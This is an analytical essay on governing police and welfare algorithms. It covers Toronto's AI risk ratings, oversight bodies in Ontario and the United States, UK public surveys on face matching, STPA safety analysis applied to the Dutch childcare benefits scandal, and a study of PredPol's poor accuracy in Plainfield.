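The list was ready in January 2024, well before the policy's December deadline. It covered five tools. The police rated their face-matching software high and the other four low: a fingerprint-matching system, two sets of licence-plate readers, and BriefCam, which searches video footage for objects and number plates.

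On 10 January, the day before the board was to discuss the list, two provincial bodies wrote to its chair. Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's information and privacy commissioner, argued in *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024) that none of the four could reasonably count as low risk under the board's own rules. All four could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, which is one criterion for the high-risk class, and fingerprint matching meets another by linking biometrics to personal information. A board official had told a committee of Canadian MPs that anything that uses "facial recognition or other biometrics" is high-risk, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

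The other letter concerned face-matching software, the one tool that the police had rated high-risk. In *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024), the Ontario Human Rights Commission said it knew of no public assessment of the software and no plan to pause its use. It couldn't tell whether the meeting papers were meant to be the report that the policy required.

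Kosseim also asked the board to take more time. Courts or prosecutors had stayed or withdrawn 68% of criminal charges in Ontario in 2018–19, so tens or even hundreds of thousands of the booking photographs might show people who had never been convicted and faced no charges. Kosseim recommended deleting these people's photographs after a short fixed period, perhaps a year, which would protect them from false matches whatever the software's error rate. Kosseim's office had also drafted guidance advising police to search the photographs only for suspects in serious offences.

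The two bodies knew more about privacy and discrimination than the board did, but they could only advise it. The Toronto Police Service's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists all four tools as low risk. It describes face matching and fingerprint matching in very similar terms, with a fixed algorithm proposing candidates and a trained specialist comparing them. The police could argue that fingerprint comparison is more familiar and better understood, but the policy doesn't classify tools on that basis.

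When a tool is rated low, the police do not have to do the two years of tracking or the public consultation. The same page describes plate readers in patrol cars as a pilot, but according to a police announcement carried by Weekly Voice, all 560 vehicles in the fleet now have them. The board did approve the plate readers in July 2023, so the public's representatives at least voted on them. The page lists only tools in use or on trial, so readers cannot tell from it whether the board has ever rejected one.

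A rule could give outside experts more influence without giving them the final decision. For example, if the privacy commissioner disputed a rating, the higher of the two ratings could apply until the board voted on the matter in public.

### Narrower definition, slower safeguards

At the same January meeting, board staff proposed a narrower definition of AI. According to the Toronto Police Services Board's notice, *Police Board to hold Hybrid Public meeting on January 11, 2024*, the original, deliberately broad definition had not caught any relevant tool that the core definition would have missed, and applying it took resources. That is a sensible reason, and the board amended the policy that day. Kosseim warned that software can easily acquire AI functions later, perhaps without its users fully realising, and recommended regularly rechecking tools that the police had classed as "non-AI".

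Other parts of the policy moved slowly. The police published a draft procedure for staff in November 2022 and took comments for a month. The new procedure was on the board's agenda for 31 May 2024, more than two years after the board adopted the policy (Toronto Police Services Board, 2024). The board has also returned to face matching. Its *Public Meeting Agenda* for 4 March 2025 includes an audit of the system for 2023 (Toronto Police Services Board, 2025).

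The most detailed check on the police came from the city's auditor. The 2022 policy required all members of the force to be trained to recognise new AI tools. The Toronto Auditor General's *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance* (2026) found no mandatory training on using AI responsibly, though some was in development. The police had few technical means of stopping staff from using unauthorised AI tools and did not actively monitor such use. The chief responded that technical controls alone could not realistically prevent unauthorised use, which is probably true of any large employer.

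The audit also found that five systems holding personal data had no records to show that the police had dealt with every warning in their privacy assessments before launch. The police replied that they either fix such risks or formally accept them, and agreed to improve the records. The auditor wants named senior people to sign for any serious risk that remains, and the board to hear about the worst ones. Otherwise, the board might approve a tool because it has had a privacy assessment, without learning that nobody acted on the findings.

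The auditor also recommended reviewing the AI policy more often than every three years. The board promised a review by the last quarter of 2027. It last amended the policy in January 2024, so a review in that quarter would miss even the existing three-year limit.

Police can also get quite far in choosing a system before any of these rules apply. In 2023 Toronto's police asked companies to present newer face-matching software, according to Ricochet's *Toronto police move to upgrade facial recognition technology raising concerns*. Such a request doesn't commit anyone to buying anything, so it doesn't trigger the risk assessment. Ricochet had to file a freedom of information request to get the full document.

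### Copies and variations in Ontario

Other police boards in Ontario have followed Toronto. The Durham Regional Police Service Board has a policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) provides for the board to review tools with a moderate to high risk of affecting some groups disproportionately. London adopted rules in 2026 that require an annual report on compliance and risk. Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework* explains that the job falls to the boards because the province has no framework of its own. A resident's protection therefore depends partly on which police force covers the area.

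Ottawa's police board approved the first phase of a face-matching project on 22 June 2026, Biometric Update's *Ottawa police take first steps towards using Idemia facial recognition* (2026) reports. The legal reviews, the privacy assessment and the rules on use all come during that phase, as does a deposit of 150,000 Canadian dollars to the vendor, out of a planned 1.26 million over five years. Toronto's policy would instead require the risk assessment before the police signed anything. Ottawa's board can still stop the project if the assessment goes badly, but by then it will have spent public money and joined a network that other forces share.

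### A vote, a hearing and an annual report

In the United States, police commissions and city councils have used several kinds of power over face recognition. In 2021, the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian body that oversees the city's police, approved a policy that the department had proposed. According to Biometric Update's *LAPD face biometrics policy approved by Commission*, officers may use face matching only to investigate crimes, respond to an imminent threat to life, or identify someone who cannot identify themselves. They may search only the county's booking photographs, which rules out services like Clearview.

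The commission unanimously approved the policy with one change, requiring the inspector general to help design an oversight system. The inspector general works for the commission, so the commission doesn't depend entirely on the chief for information. Toronto's board can similarly order an independent review, but it has to decide to do so each time.

The Los Angeles rules are clear about permitted uses, but "investigate crimes" covers shoplifting as well as murder, so they are looser than the guidance Kosseim drafted for Ontario. They also set no limit on errors. The campaign group Stop Spying LAPD objected that the software misidentifies people of colour, women, transgender people and young people, and the department answered that human analysts would investigate every match.

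A public hearing can affect police policy without a vote. On 5 February 2026, Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission heard several hours of public comment on a proposed face-matching policy. The next day the police department banned its officers from using the technology and dropped its plans to acquire it, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. The department still thought the technology useful but valued public trust more. The ban is only a directive from the chief, however, so a later chief could withdraw it without another hearing.

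A city council can make such limits harder to undo by passing an ordinance, a local law that binds the police. At the time of the Los Angeles vote, Oakland was the latest of several Californian cities to restrict police face matching. Under Oakland's surveillance ordinance, the police submit annual reports on each technology to a Privacy Advisory Commission, which advises the council.

Such a report can reveal police practices that the written policy omits. According to the minutes of the Privacy Advisory Commission (2023) for 6 July, a police captain acknowledged that the department shared data from ShotSpotter, the gunshot detector, with the district attorney, although the policy didn't mention this. The captain told the commission that the policy would have to change. Sharing evidence with a prosecutor is not improper in itself, but the policy that elected politicians had approved no longer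 matched what the police did, and the commission found this out through a routine review.

An ethics committee attached to a police force is usually in a weaker position than Oakland's commission, because its advice goes to the same force it is assessing. Outsiders can't tell whether the force followed the advice unless both the advice and the force's reply are public. By contrast, Britain's planned regulator would be able to take a force to court.

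### Can the checkers check?

In both Toronto and Los Angeles, much of the protection comes from people reviewing the software's output. Toronto's policy bans any tool unless a qualified person evaluates its recommendations. For face matching, two trained analysts examine the candidates, and then the investigator must find further evidence.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on human review and concludes, from research on how people use algorithms, that people mostly can't do this review reliably. Green thinks such policies can do harm, because they make flawed tools seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the official who made the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the human checks work, publish the justification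 and evidence, and wait for democratic approval.

Toronto's board provides the approval that Green wants. But the sixteen headings of the chief's report cover evidence that the technology is accurate and leave out whether the analysts catch its mistakes. Two specialists who compare faces for a living may well do better than the police investigators in Britain who didn't know they had to corroborate a match. The board could test this by having the force add candidates it knows are wrong to the analysts' work and count how many the analysts reject.

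### A state authority with police at the table

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has drafted a framework for American state laws that would create a stronger body than any of these. Police could not lawfully use a covered AI system without approval from a proper authority, which could be the state legislature, a city council, a new Public Safety AI Authority acting within broad limits set by the legislature, or even the police agency itself after giving notice and taking public comments.

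If a state created the authority as a new agency, its members would include the attorney general, the head of the state police, the public defender, the chief information officer and people from civil rights organisations, and they would decide by majority vote. The authority would have its own staff and a council of advisers in law, criminology, ethics and computer science. It could demand documents, issue binding orders, award damages and make agencies stop using a system whose benefits no longer justified its costs.

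This would give the decision-makers the expertise of Ontario's two commissions and also the power to refuse, which the commissions lacked. The proposal also covers privately owned systems that police can access, such as cameras run by a homeowners' association, so a force couldn't avoid the rules by using someone else's system.

But the framework doesn't set error limits either. An agency must show, using generally accepted measures, that its system performs as expected, and the approving body must find that the expected benefits justify the risks. The drafters think that no single measure can prove that a system works, and that experts haven't agreed on how to weigh all the costs and benefits, so they would require the approving body to explain its judgment instead. That is reasonable, but one state's authority could accept ten times as many false alerts as a neighbouring state's. The last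 of the four routes, self-approval, would let the police judge whether their own system was good enough to launch. The authority would still have to make them stop using it if monitoring later showed that it wasn't worth its costs, and the framework also provides for external audits.

### Does outside approval slow the police down?

Many police officers think outside approval delays useful tools. Police can use a plate reader to find a missing child, and if a child is not found in time, the family will never know whether an earlier launch would have helped. After the Milwaukee ban, the city's police union argued that face matching generates leads in violent crimes and that the department should have adopted oversight and safeguards instead of removing the tool. But the union was objecting to a ban, and it supported community input.

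Toronto's record doesn't suggest that the board delayed tools much. Patrol cars across the city have plate readers. In January 2024 the human rights commission knew of no plan to pause face matching, and the privacy commissioner complained that the board was moving too quickly. The safeguards took years. In reply to the auditor, the police said several improvements depended on extra money and staff, and gave the end of 2028 as the completion date for the AI training and controls. The police could fairly complain that the policy gave them a lot of work without the people to do it.

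Ottawa's police tested face matching for 60 days in 2018 and 2019, but didn't get approval for the first phase until 2026. That gap is evidence of a slow board only if the police were asking for approval in the meantime. To measure the delay, a board would have to publish the dates when the police proposed each tool, got approval for it and launched it.

The Policing Project would reduce the assessment burden with standard templates, pilots and waivers. An agency could skip part of the assessment if its system closely resembled an approved one, or if a full assessment would put people at risk or make critical operations impossible. Every waiver would be public. The exception for similar systems would save the most work, but similar software isn't enough, because the error-cost ratio also depends on the crowd. The framework sensibly requires similar deployment conditions too, so an agency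 asking for this waiver should have to show that its crowd and watchlist resemble those in the original approval.

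## What say should the public and the people at risk have?

Police boards and parliaments act for the public, but their vote is not enough consent for a camera that scans everyone in a street, because hardly anyone chooses a councillor for their view of face matching. Cressida Dick, who then led London's Metropolitan Police, wanted "a political decision informed by what the public want", according to *Beyond face value* (2019), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

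Ordinary people also know things that engineers and officials don't. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) commissioned focus groups on police face matching in the winter of 2024–25, including one with former offenders. A participant in that group doubted that an officer in the street would overrule a match on a phone. The participant thought the officer would arrest the person "to be sure", and "that's eight hours they're not going to get back". An engineer who had counted a false alert as a few minutes' delay would have to revise that estimate.

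The general public's approval is not enough, because the people a system protects can't consent on behalf of those it flags by mistake.

### What two large surveys found

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) gives the views of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. The researchers drew them at random from a standing panel in January 2025, with extra people from ethnic minorities and South Wales. Police face matching was supported by 64% and opposed by 11%. Support varied with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all.

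Respondents also judged particular uses, and 88% said that looking for suspects with a camera van was at least sometimes acceptable. That includes the 29% who answered "sometimes", which could mean only after a terrorist attack. While 81% accepted live matching at airports, only 37% accepted it on residential streets. Of the 306 people who first said that looking for suspects this way was never acceptable, more than half accepted it for murder when shown a list of offences, and only 30% rejected it for every offence. Answers this specific would help legislators write rules on permitted uses.

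The ICO's February 2025 survey of 3,216 UK adults found that 63% were comfortable with police face matching. The figure was 83% among people who thought the technology accurate and 30% among those who thought it inaccurate. This gap doesn't show that better accuracy would win people over, since people who already like the technology may be more likely to believe it works. Respondents could also pick three priorities for regulation. Accuracy was the most common choice (53%), followed by police training (35%) and lack of bias (33%), and 56% chose at least one rule on personal data.

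In August 2026 the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* described public support as conditional on the technology being accurate, unbiased and respectful of privacy. It also reported that audits of five police forces had found that checks on accuracy and bias needed urgent attention. If support depends on those conditions, the police can't rely on the 63% without doing the checks.

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded, so campaigners and ministers can each cite a majority. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, reports a poll in which more than 60% feared that face matching would wrongly implicate them. In the Home Office survey, 49% ticked "risk of false identification" in a list of concerns.

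### Approving of a tool and choosing its error rate

None of the Home Office's published questions asked people how many errors they would accept. Its description of live matching ends with an officer reviewing the match and approaching the individual, and doesn't mention that the individual could be the wrong person. Someone who found the van acceptable might have assumed 1 false alert in 20, or none.

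The ICO's survey came closer because it asked about a trade-off. In it, 70% of respondents said the police should tell people where they are using live matching. After being told that wanted people might then cover their faces or stay away, 61% put effectiveness ahead of openness. So opinions can look quite different once people see the drawbacks of what they asked for. But this trade-off was between secrecy and arrests, and the survey question did not cover false alerts and missed cases.

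One Londoner in the focus groups preferred a secret system that was 100% accurate to an announced one that was 91% accurate. No vendor can supply a 100% accurate system, so a survey question about error rates would have to offer achievable options, such as the two settings in the invented example. The answers would probably depend on what the wanted people had done and how long officers held those flagged by mistake, and the survey could vary both.

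The Home Office questionnaire took about 15 minutes, which is not long to explain why most alerts can be false when the software is right about 99.9% of passers-by. In a citizens' jury, a small group of residents has more time to hear evidence, question experts and argue before giving a view. The Ada Lovelace Institute planned a similar body, a Citizens' Biometrics Council, to follow its 2019 survey. A jury is too small to measure national opinion, but it could show whether people who understand the figures agree on a number, and what reasons they give.

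### A consultation and fifty vans

The British government's consultation on its planned law gave different results from its survey. Big Brother Watch said the public had "spoken loud and clear" that face matching was turning Britain into a surveillance state. The Home Office concluded that the public supported a specific law, though people disagreed about what it should contain. Both may be right, since opponents of the cameras could well want a law to restrict them. But anyone could reply to the consultation, and people with strong feelings are more likely to, so we can't tell from the replies how common a view is.

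The Home Office had expected that some groups would not respond to a traditional consultation, so it planned to approach them separately. It published the results in November 2026 as *Police use of facial recognition technology: a public dialogue*. In Biometric Update's account, participants wanted regular audits, special training for dealing with misidentifications and consequences for deliberate misuse. They also wanted members of the public and academics on the oversight body, alongside the police or the Home Office. These conditions are sensible, but none sets a limit on errors. Some participants worried about slow police responses to crime, and others about racial profiling. The account treats the dialogue and the consultation as one exercise, so some of these requests may have come from the wider public.

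Researchers at the University of Reading point out that the government also announced an increase from ten live facial recognition vans to 50 while the consultation was still open. Liberty called outright opposition a legitimate view, but used its response to seek safeguards because the Home Office and the police were already committed to the technology. Big Brother Watch complains in *Legal framework arrives too late after expansion of 'indiscriminate' live facial recognition* that ministers then held the responses for over six months while use spread.

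A government can reasonably decide to use a technology and consult the public only on the rules, but it should say so, because people who think they are being asked whether to have cameras will feel cheated when their answer doesn't matter. Scotland consulted the public before deciding on live matching. An event in Edinburgh in May 2025, part of the Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation* (2025), followed online surveys and focus groups. In November 2026 the country was still considering whether to adopt live matching, according to Biometric Update's *Police Scotland demonstrates live facial recognition as calls for legislation grow*.

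Early engagement can also turn into persuasion. Scotland's chief inspector of constabulary has called for faster adoption, and a senior officer said it was up to the police "to help people recognise the value of new technologies", which sounds more like persuading than listening. *Police use of facial recognition technology* (2022), an article on public involvement in police policy, recommends public input when a force buys a system, uses it and assesses the results, with accurate information available to everyone from the start. Toronto's rules come fairly close to this, as they call for consultation before approval and after launch.

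### Sixty people and a crime map

In the summer of 2019, Haque, Saxena and colleagues had 39 community members, 14 technical experts and seven law enforcement agents in Milwaukee use a crime map of the city, rather than surveying them about a system they had never used (*Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, 2024). The software spread each recorded robbery, theft or stolen vehicle over the surrounding area, so that places with many crimes nearby showed up as hotspots. Participants could change how far it spread them. A short distance gives many small hotspots and a long one merges them, so the choice of distance can change which streets police patrol, even when the crime records are the same.

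The law enforcement agents often accepted the first map they saw. Community members and technical experts were more likely to change the settings and produce other maps. The residents learned that hotspots were estimates that changed with the settings, compared them with what they knew of the area, and questioned the tool's purpose.

A laboratory study of seven agents can't show how police behave on duty, and the agents may have had little reason to experiment. They cared more about district boundaries and how crimes related to each other, and the map didn't help much with either. No one chose an error rate, such as how many wasted patrols to accept for each burglary prevented. But the study is evidence against the idea that only professionals can examine a technical setting. If officers tend to accept the first map, whoever picks the default settings has a good deal of influence over where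 officers go.

### Six maps of a Dutch welfare tool

Outsiders can also spot hazards. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied Avola, which helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. Avola applies rules taken from the law and doesn't score anyone's risk, but a mistake can still cost a family its income.

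Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, two for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city, and two for civil-society groups. Six came to the mapping workshops. The researchers gave each a large printed map of the information about Avola in the city's public algorithm register, with a few additions from other documents, and asked them to add what was missing and mark what was unclear. The researchers then combined the six maps and used STPA, the system-safety method, to work out how the tool could cause harm.

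According to the register, a caseworker always makes the decision. A civil-society participant objected that the register can't show the conditions caseworkers work under, such as whether they are short of time or must justify in writing any departure from the software's advice. An ombudsman's employee said that personal data might be out of date. Together, these problems could plausibly lead the city to refuse someone who is entitled to help, because Avola uses an old record and the caseworker trusts its advice, believing that it only applies the law. If that person complains, staff may treat the complaint as a single case and never notice a pattern.

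The register shows that the city has assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights, but it doesn't include the findings. The researchers obtained the assessment, in which city staff were asked which error measures the city used. They wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city's aldermen depend on such assessments when they approve or reject a system, and they can't limit errors if nobody has counted them.

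These are possible accidents, and the researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They drew the first map, read internal documents and did the final analysis themselves, so some of the hazards came more from them than from the participants. The ombudsman's staff added least to the maps. One of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" shown. No benefit claimant took part, and nobody was asked how many wrongful refusals would be too many.

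### When most people accept a risk to a few

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, of whom 5,000 belong to a minority whose faces the software handles badly. It wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the majority and 1 in 1,000 of the minority. That makes about 9.5 false alerts among the majority and five among the minority, so a twentieth of the people get about a third of the false alerts. The overall rate is about 1 in 7,000, and a survey might well find that most people accept it. A larger survey wouldn't give the minority more weight, because they would still be a twentieth of the sample.

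In Britain, the Home Office found White respondents more likely to support police face matching and Black respondents more likely to oppose it. Ethnic minority respondents were also more likely to say that they would avoid, or think about avoiding, a place where the police were using live matching. Across the whole sample, 21% said they might stay away or cut a visit short, which is a harm even if the software never makes a mistake.

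In the ICO survey, 70% of Black men were comfortable with police face matching, but only 40% of Black women were. Although the difference was statistically significant, the weighted sample included only 111 Black people, so the 40% figure is based on a few dozen women. We learn least from a general survey about the groups for whom errors are most likely. Liberty reports that the police have put hundreds of children on watchlists, some as young as 12, but the Home Office surveyed nobody under 16.

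*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020), a short position paper, argues against settling such questions by adding up votes. Its example is software that predicts reoffending, where officials may care most about overall accuracy and defendants about false alerts. The paper proposes that the groups meet and explain their reasons to each other, and accepts that they may not agree. Shen and colleagues haven't tested the idea. If the groups still disagree, someone has to decide, and a minority can lose even if it has explained its reasons well.

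A limit that applies separately to each group gives firmer protection. With a limit of 1 false alert in 5,000, the system in the example would pass on its overall rate but fail for the minority. The majority could still choose the limit, but the operator might have to raise the threshold for everyone to meet it, and the majority would then share the harm from the additional missed cases.

### Can ombudsmen and campaigners speak for them?

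People usually know when an agency has harmed them, but they often need legal or technical help to prove it. De Troya and colleagues therefore suggest that governments work with organisations that already act for affected people, instead of trying to involve those people in designing every system. A Dutch city council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil-society groups cannot compel a city to cooperate, but they can do research, campaign and lobby people who can.

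There are good reasons to have ombudsmen and campaign groups represent the people at risk. A claimant who has just lost an income is unlikely to have time for a three-hour workshop on software, while an ombudsman sees many cases and can compare them. Liberty supported Edward Bridges when he took South Wales Police to court. Campaigners can also step in before a launch. In August 2026, eight groups wrote to Nottinghamshire Police asking it to halt a planned roll-out of live matching (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*).

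But the affected people didn't choose these representatives and can't dismiss them. An ombudsman hears from people who complain, and may never hear from someone who doesn't know that software was involved or is afraid of losing more money. Campaign groups have positions of their own. Big Brother Watch opposes live face matching, yet an ICO survey found that people who had been arrested or convicted were about as comfortable with police face matching as everyone else. Black men and Black women also answered differently in that survey, so claims about what "the Black community" thinks should be made with caution.

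The eight groups that wrote to Nottinghamshire mostly campaign on privacy, civil liberties or policing. A woman whose violent former partner walks past a camera undetected is also at risk, and she might want a victims' organisation to speak for her. A body that consults only one side will hear about only one of the two errors, false alarms or missed cases, that the error-cost ratio compares.

Governments can reduce these problems by asking intermediaries to say whom they consulted, and by paying affected people to check the intermediaries' work. In the Dutch case, the ombudsman could have shown the six maps to a dozen people whose benefits the city had wrongly refused. Those people would have known whether the letter explained the decision, and whether anyone answered when they complained.

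## Can the criteria be settled in advance?

A public body has the most freedom to shape a public-safety decision system before it signs the contract, but that is also when it knows least about how the system will behave. Some criteria don't depend on that knowledge. A parliament can forbid arrests on a face match alone without seeing the software. But nobody can know how many false alerts a camera will raise in a particular street until it has scanned the people who walk there.

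System safety has the most thorough method for writing criteria early. It is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method behind the Avola study.

### From a loss to a rule

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. Analysts can start before anyone has designed the system, and they can correct earlier steps as they learn more.

The analysts begin by asking the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. These can be deaths and injuries, but *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on ethical requirements for AI, also lists loss of fairness. For each loss, the analysts look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to the loss in bad conditions. At a nuclear power plant, for example, the wind helps determine whether a radioactive leak reaches a town. Engineers can't control the wind, so they treat the leak as the hazard. The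 analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, so "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart".

Next they draw a diagram of who controls what, with an arrow down for each instruction and an arrow up for the information that comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on assumptions about the situation, which can be wrong. The diagram alone can expose mistakes, such as a manager who has to make a decision but never receives the information it requires.

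In the third step, analysts ask how each action in the diagram could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities: someone fails to take the action when it is needed, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a competent person or a working machine might do this. Newcomers can get stuck here, which is one reason Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*.

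The analysts assume the worst case throughout. They keep every danger on the list, however unlikely, even if a safeguard already exists.

### An officer who won't let go

The table applies these steps, much shortened, to live face matching.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Losses | Police hold an innocent person because of a match. Someone the police could have caught hurts another person. |
| Hazards | Officers hold people with nothing but a match against them. The cameras run while nobody knows how many wanted people they miss. |
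| Safety constraints | Officers must have evidence besides the match before they hold anyone. The force must measure missed cases before it relies on the cameras. |
| Control structure | A senior officer instructs the camera team, which sets up the software, which alerts officers in the street. Alerts and the results of stops go back up. |
| Unsafe action | An officer goes on holding someone who has already shown valid identity documents. |
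| Loss scenario | The officer has heard that the software is right about 99.9% of passers-by, so takes the match as near certain and suspects the documents. |

The unsafe action resembles what officers did to Shaun Thompson. At Setting A in the invented example, the officer would be right about the 99.9% figure, but most alerts would still be false. The scenario suggests criteria unrelated to the algorithm, which could require the force to tell officers what share of alerts is false at the settings in use, limit how long a stop can last, and name a supervisor who can end it. The diagram also shows no feedback about missed cases, which a test watchlist provides.

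STPA doesn't determine the time limit for a police stop. Leveson and Thomas leave gaps for numbers in their early constraints, such as one requiring an aircraft to slow down within "TBD" (to be determined) seconds of landing. Engineers can calculate that number from data on runways and brakes, but for the police stop, someone has to weigh a passer-by's time against the chance of releasing a wanted person.

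STPA also doesn't give a tolerable number of false alerts. It defines a hazard as a state that designers want to prevent altogether. "Aircraft in flight" isn't a hazard, even though a flight can end in a crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. A face-matching system with any useful threshold will raise some false alerts, so an analyst who lists them as a hazard has in effect decided against the cameras. STPA works well for analyzing what officials do after a false alert, but someone else has to set the error-cost ratio.

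### Six losses and no constraints

Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, tried STPA on a much larger subject, the Dutch social security system. They studied two national agencies, the Unemployment Insurance Agency and the Social Insurance Bank, which use algorithms to award benefits and enforce the rules. They drew on documents and interviews. Segeren (2024), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain*, the thesis on which the paper is based, lists eight interviewees, only one of them from the two agencies.

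They identified six losses. People may receive benefits unjustly, miss benefits they are entitled to, get the wrong amount, face unjust or disproportionate investigations, get inefficient help, or be unable to exercise their rights. Three hazards can lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| An algorithm uses flawed logic | Wrong amounts, unjust investigations, inefficient help |
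| An algorithm uses flawed information | Unjust receipt of benefits, wrong amounts, unjust investigations |
| Citizens misunderstand what part algorithms play | Unjust receipt of benefits, unclaimed benefits, people unable to exercise their rights |

They left out specific constraints because their research was about understanding losses and hazards. They also found constraints difficult to provide, given the type of system and the breadth of the study.

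Leveson and Thomas call the step from hazard to constraint straightforward. It works in their aviation example because aviation already has standards for the distance between aircraft, so the reversed hazard refers to an existing number. Dutch social security has no such standard for investigating claimants. Reversing the first hazard in the table gives "algorithms must not use flawed logic", which nobody could check until someone had said what counts as flawed. Leveson and Thomas warn against putting the word "unsafe" into a hazard for the same reason.

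A narrower study would have removed part of the difficulty. The two agencies exchange data with municipalities and others through a shared network, so an error or a different definition in one database can change a payment elsewhere. An analyst who studied only that exchange could write a criterion requiring an official to check any automatic change that cuts a payment by more than a certain amount, but the amount would still be unspecified.

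The rest of the difficulty is disagreement about what the agencies are for. Segeren and colleagues describe them as caught in several "double binds". Politicians push them to standardise and be efficient but also want them to treat each claimant with care. They have to serve citizens and also catch fraud, and they try to find solutions that fit the individual but must treat everyone equally. The researchers say that constraints are hard to write in a field where people dispute what is safe, though they don't name these conflicts as the reason for leaving the constraints out.

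Two of the losses on their list conflict, because more checks would mean fewer people receiving benefits unjustly but more unjust investigations. A constraint therefore has to set how much of one loss the agencies should accept to avoid the other, which is the error-cost ratio again.

Political priorities have also changed over time. In the early 2010s Dutch politics favoured efficiency and action against fraud. After the childcare benefits scandal the emphasis moved to care and service, and recently it has returned to efficiency, with AI and staff shortages cited as reasons. An agency that had fixed a limit on investigations in 2012 would probably have found it indefensible by 2021. The agencies also had no obvious arbiter. The new Dutch algorithm watchdog, where Segeren was an intern during the research and later took a job, had no formal powers at the time.

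### Three faults at the Dutch tax office

The childcare benefits scandal shows what can go wrong when nobody has written the constraints. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reports that more than 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud, a higher figure than the Delft thesis's 20,000 parents. Many ran up heavy debts and had to sell their homes or cars. Some couples divorced, and some people killed themselves. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) applied STPA to the tax office afterwards and found three faults that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

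Several divisions of the office could enter and update risk signals about people in one central database, and each followed its own standards. Caseworkers couldn't tell who had registered, changed or acted on a signal. The office could have prevented this by requiring every signal to show its source, date and evidence, and by making one named division responsible for each signal. It didn't need operating experience to think of these requirements. An STPA diagram would have shown several controllers acting on the same database, which can lead each to assume that another has taken responsibility.

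The office also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models flagged any signal about someone on the list and sent it to a caseworker for a personal check. This extra scrutiny made caseworkers more likely to find fraud, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019 the office used data from the list to train and test those same models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, according to a 2021 investigation by the accountancy firm PwC that Enbergs and colleagues cite.

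An error limit might well have missed this fault. Suppose 10% of claims contain a mistake, both among people on the list and among everyone else. Caseworkers check everyone on the list and one in ten of the others, so their records show mistakes for 10% of listed people and 1% of the rest. A model trained on those records will rate listed people as ten times as risky, although the two groups have the same rate of mistakes. The model will also look accurate if the office tests it on more records of the same kind.

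So the useful criteria would have concerned the data and the list. The office could have barred training on data from the list and checked a random sample of people outside it to see how common mistakes were. It could also have let each listing lapse after a year unless an official renewed it on new evidence. That rule would probably have shortened many people's time on the list even if nobody had noticed the loop. The designers also had a precedent in crime prediction. Dobbe describes a similar loop there, in which police make more arrests in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and the software then learns from those arrests.

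The remaining fault was a misunderstanding about a box labelled "1x1", which marked a case for further assessment when someone had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took a ticked box as proof of fraud. People with a ticked box lost the right to a personal payment plan.

If the office had adopted the criterion that nobody may lose a payment plan unless an official has established fraud, the collectors would have believed they were following it. A better version would let a collector refuse a plan only with the written finding of fraud in front of them, so that the rule no longer depended on what a box meant. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, argue that staff errors often come from the working environment, for instance because staff lack the right information,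 which fits the collectors well.

Probably no one would have written the better version before launch. The analyst would have had to include the debt collection centre in the diagram, although it was a long way from the risk models, and then guess that its staff would misread a code. Once the system was running, someone could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by asking ten collectors what the box meant. Enbergs and colleagues also already knew what had gone wrong, so their analysis is better evidence that STPA can explain such faults than that it would have predicted them.

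### Eighty predictions a day

Error rates are harder to settle beforehand than rules about databases. Durham's HART tool did worse on new cases than on the data used to build it. In Plainfield, New Jersey, nobody had stated what performance to expect.

In 2018 the police in Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, subscribed to PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which predicts where and when certain crimes will happen. Each prediction covered a square about 500 feet by 500 feet during one police shift. In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 predictions with reported crimes. Fewer than 100 were right, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, and 0.1% for burglary. The software matched 34, or 10%, of the 336 reported crimes of the kinds it predicted.

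The police had hoped the software would improve their work but had not defined what improvement meant. Captain David Guarino, quoted in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), guessed that the department had wanted to be more effective at reducing crime. Because the department had stated no minimum level of performance, nobody could say that the software had failed.

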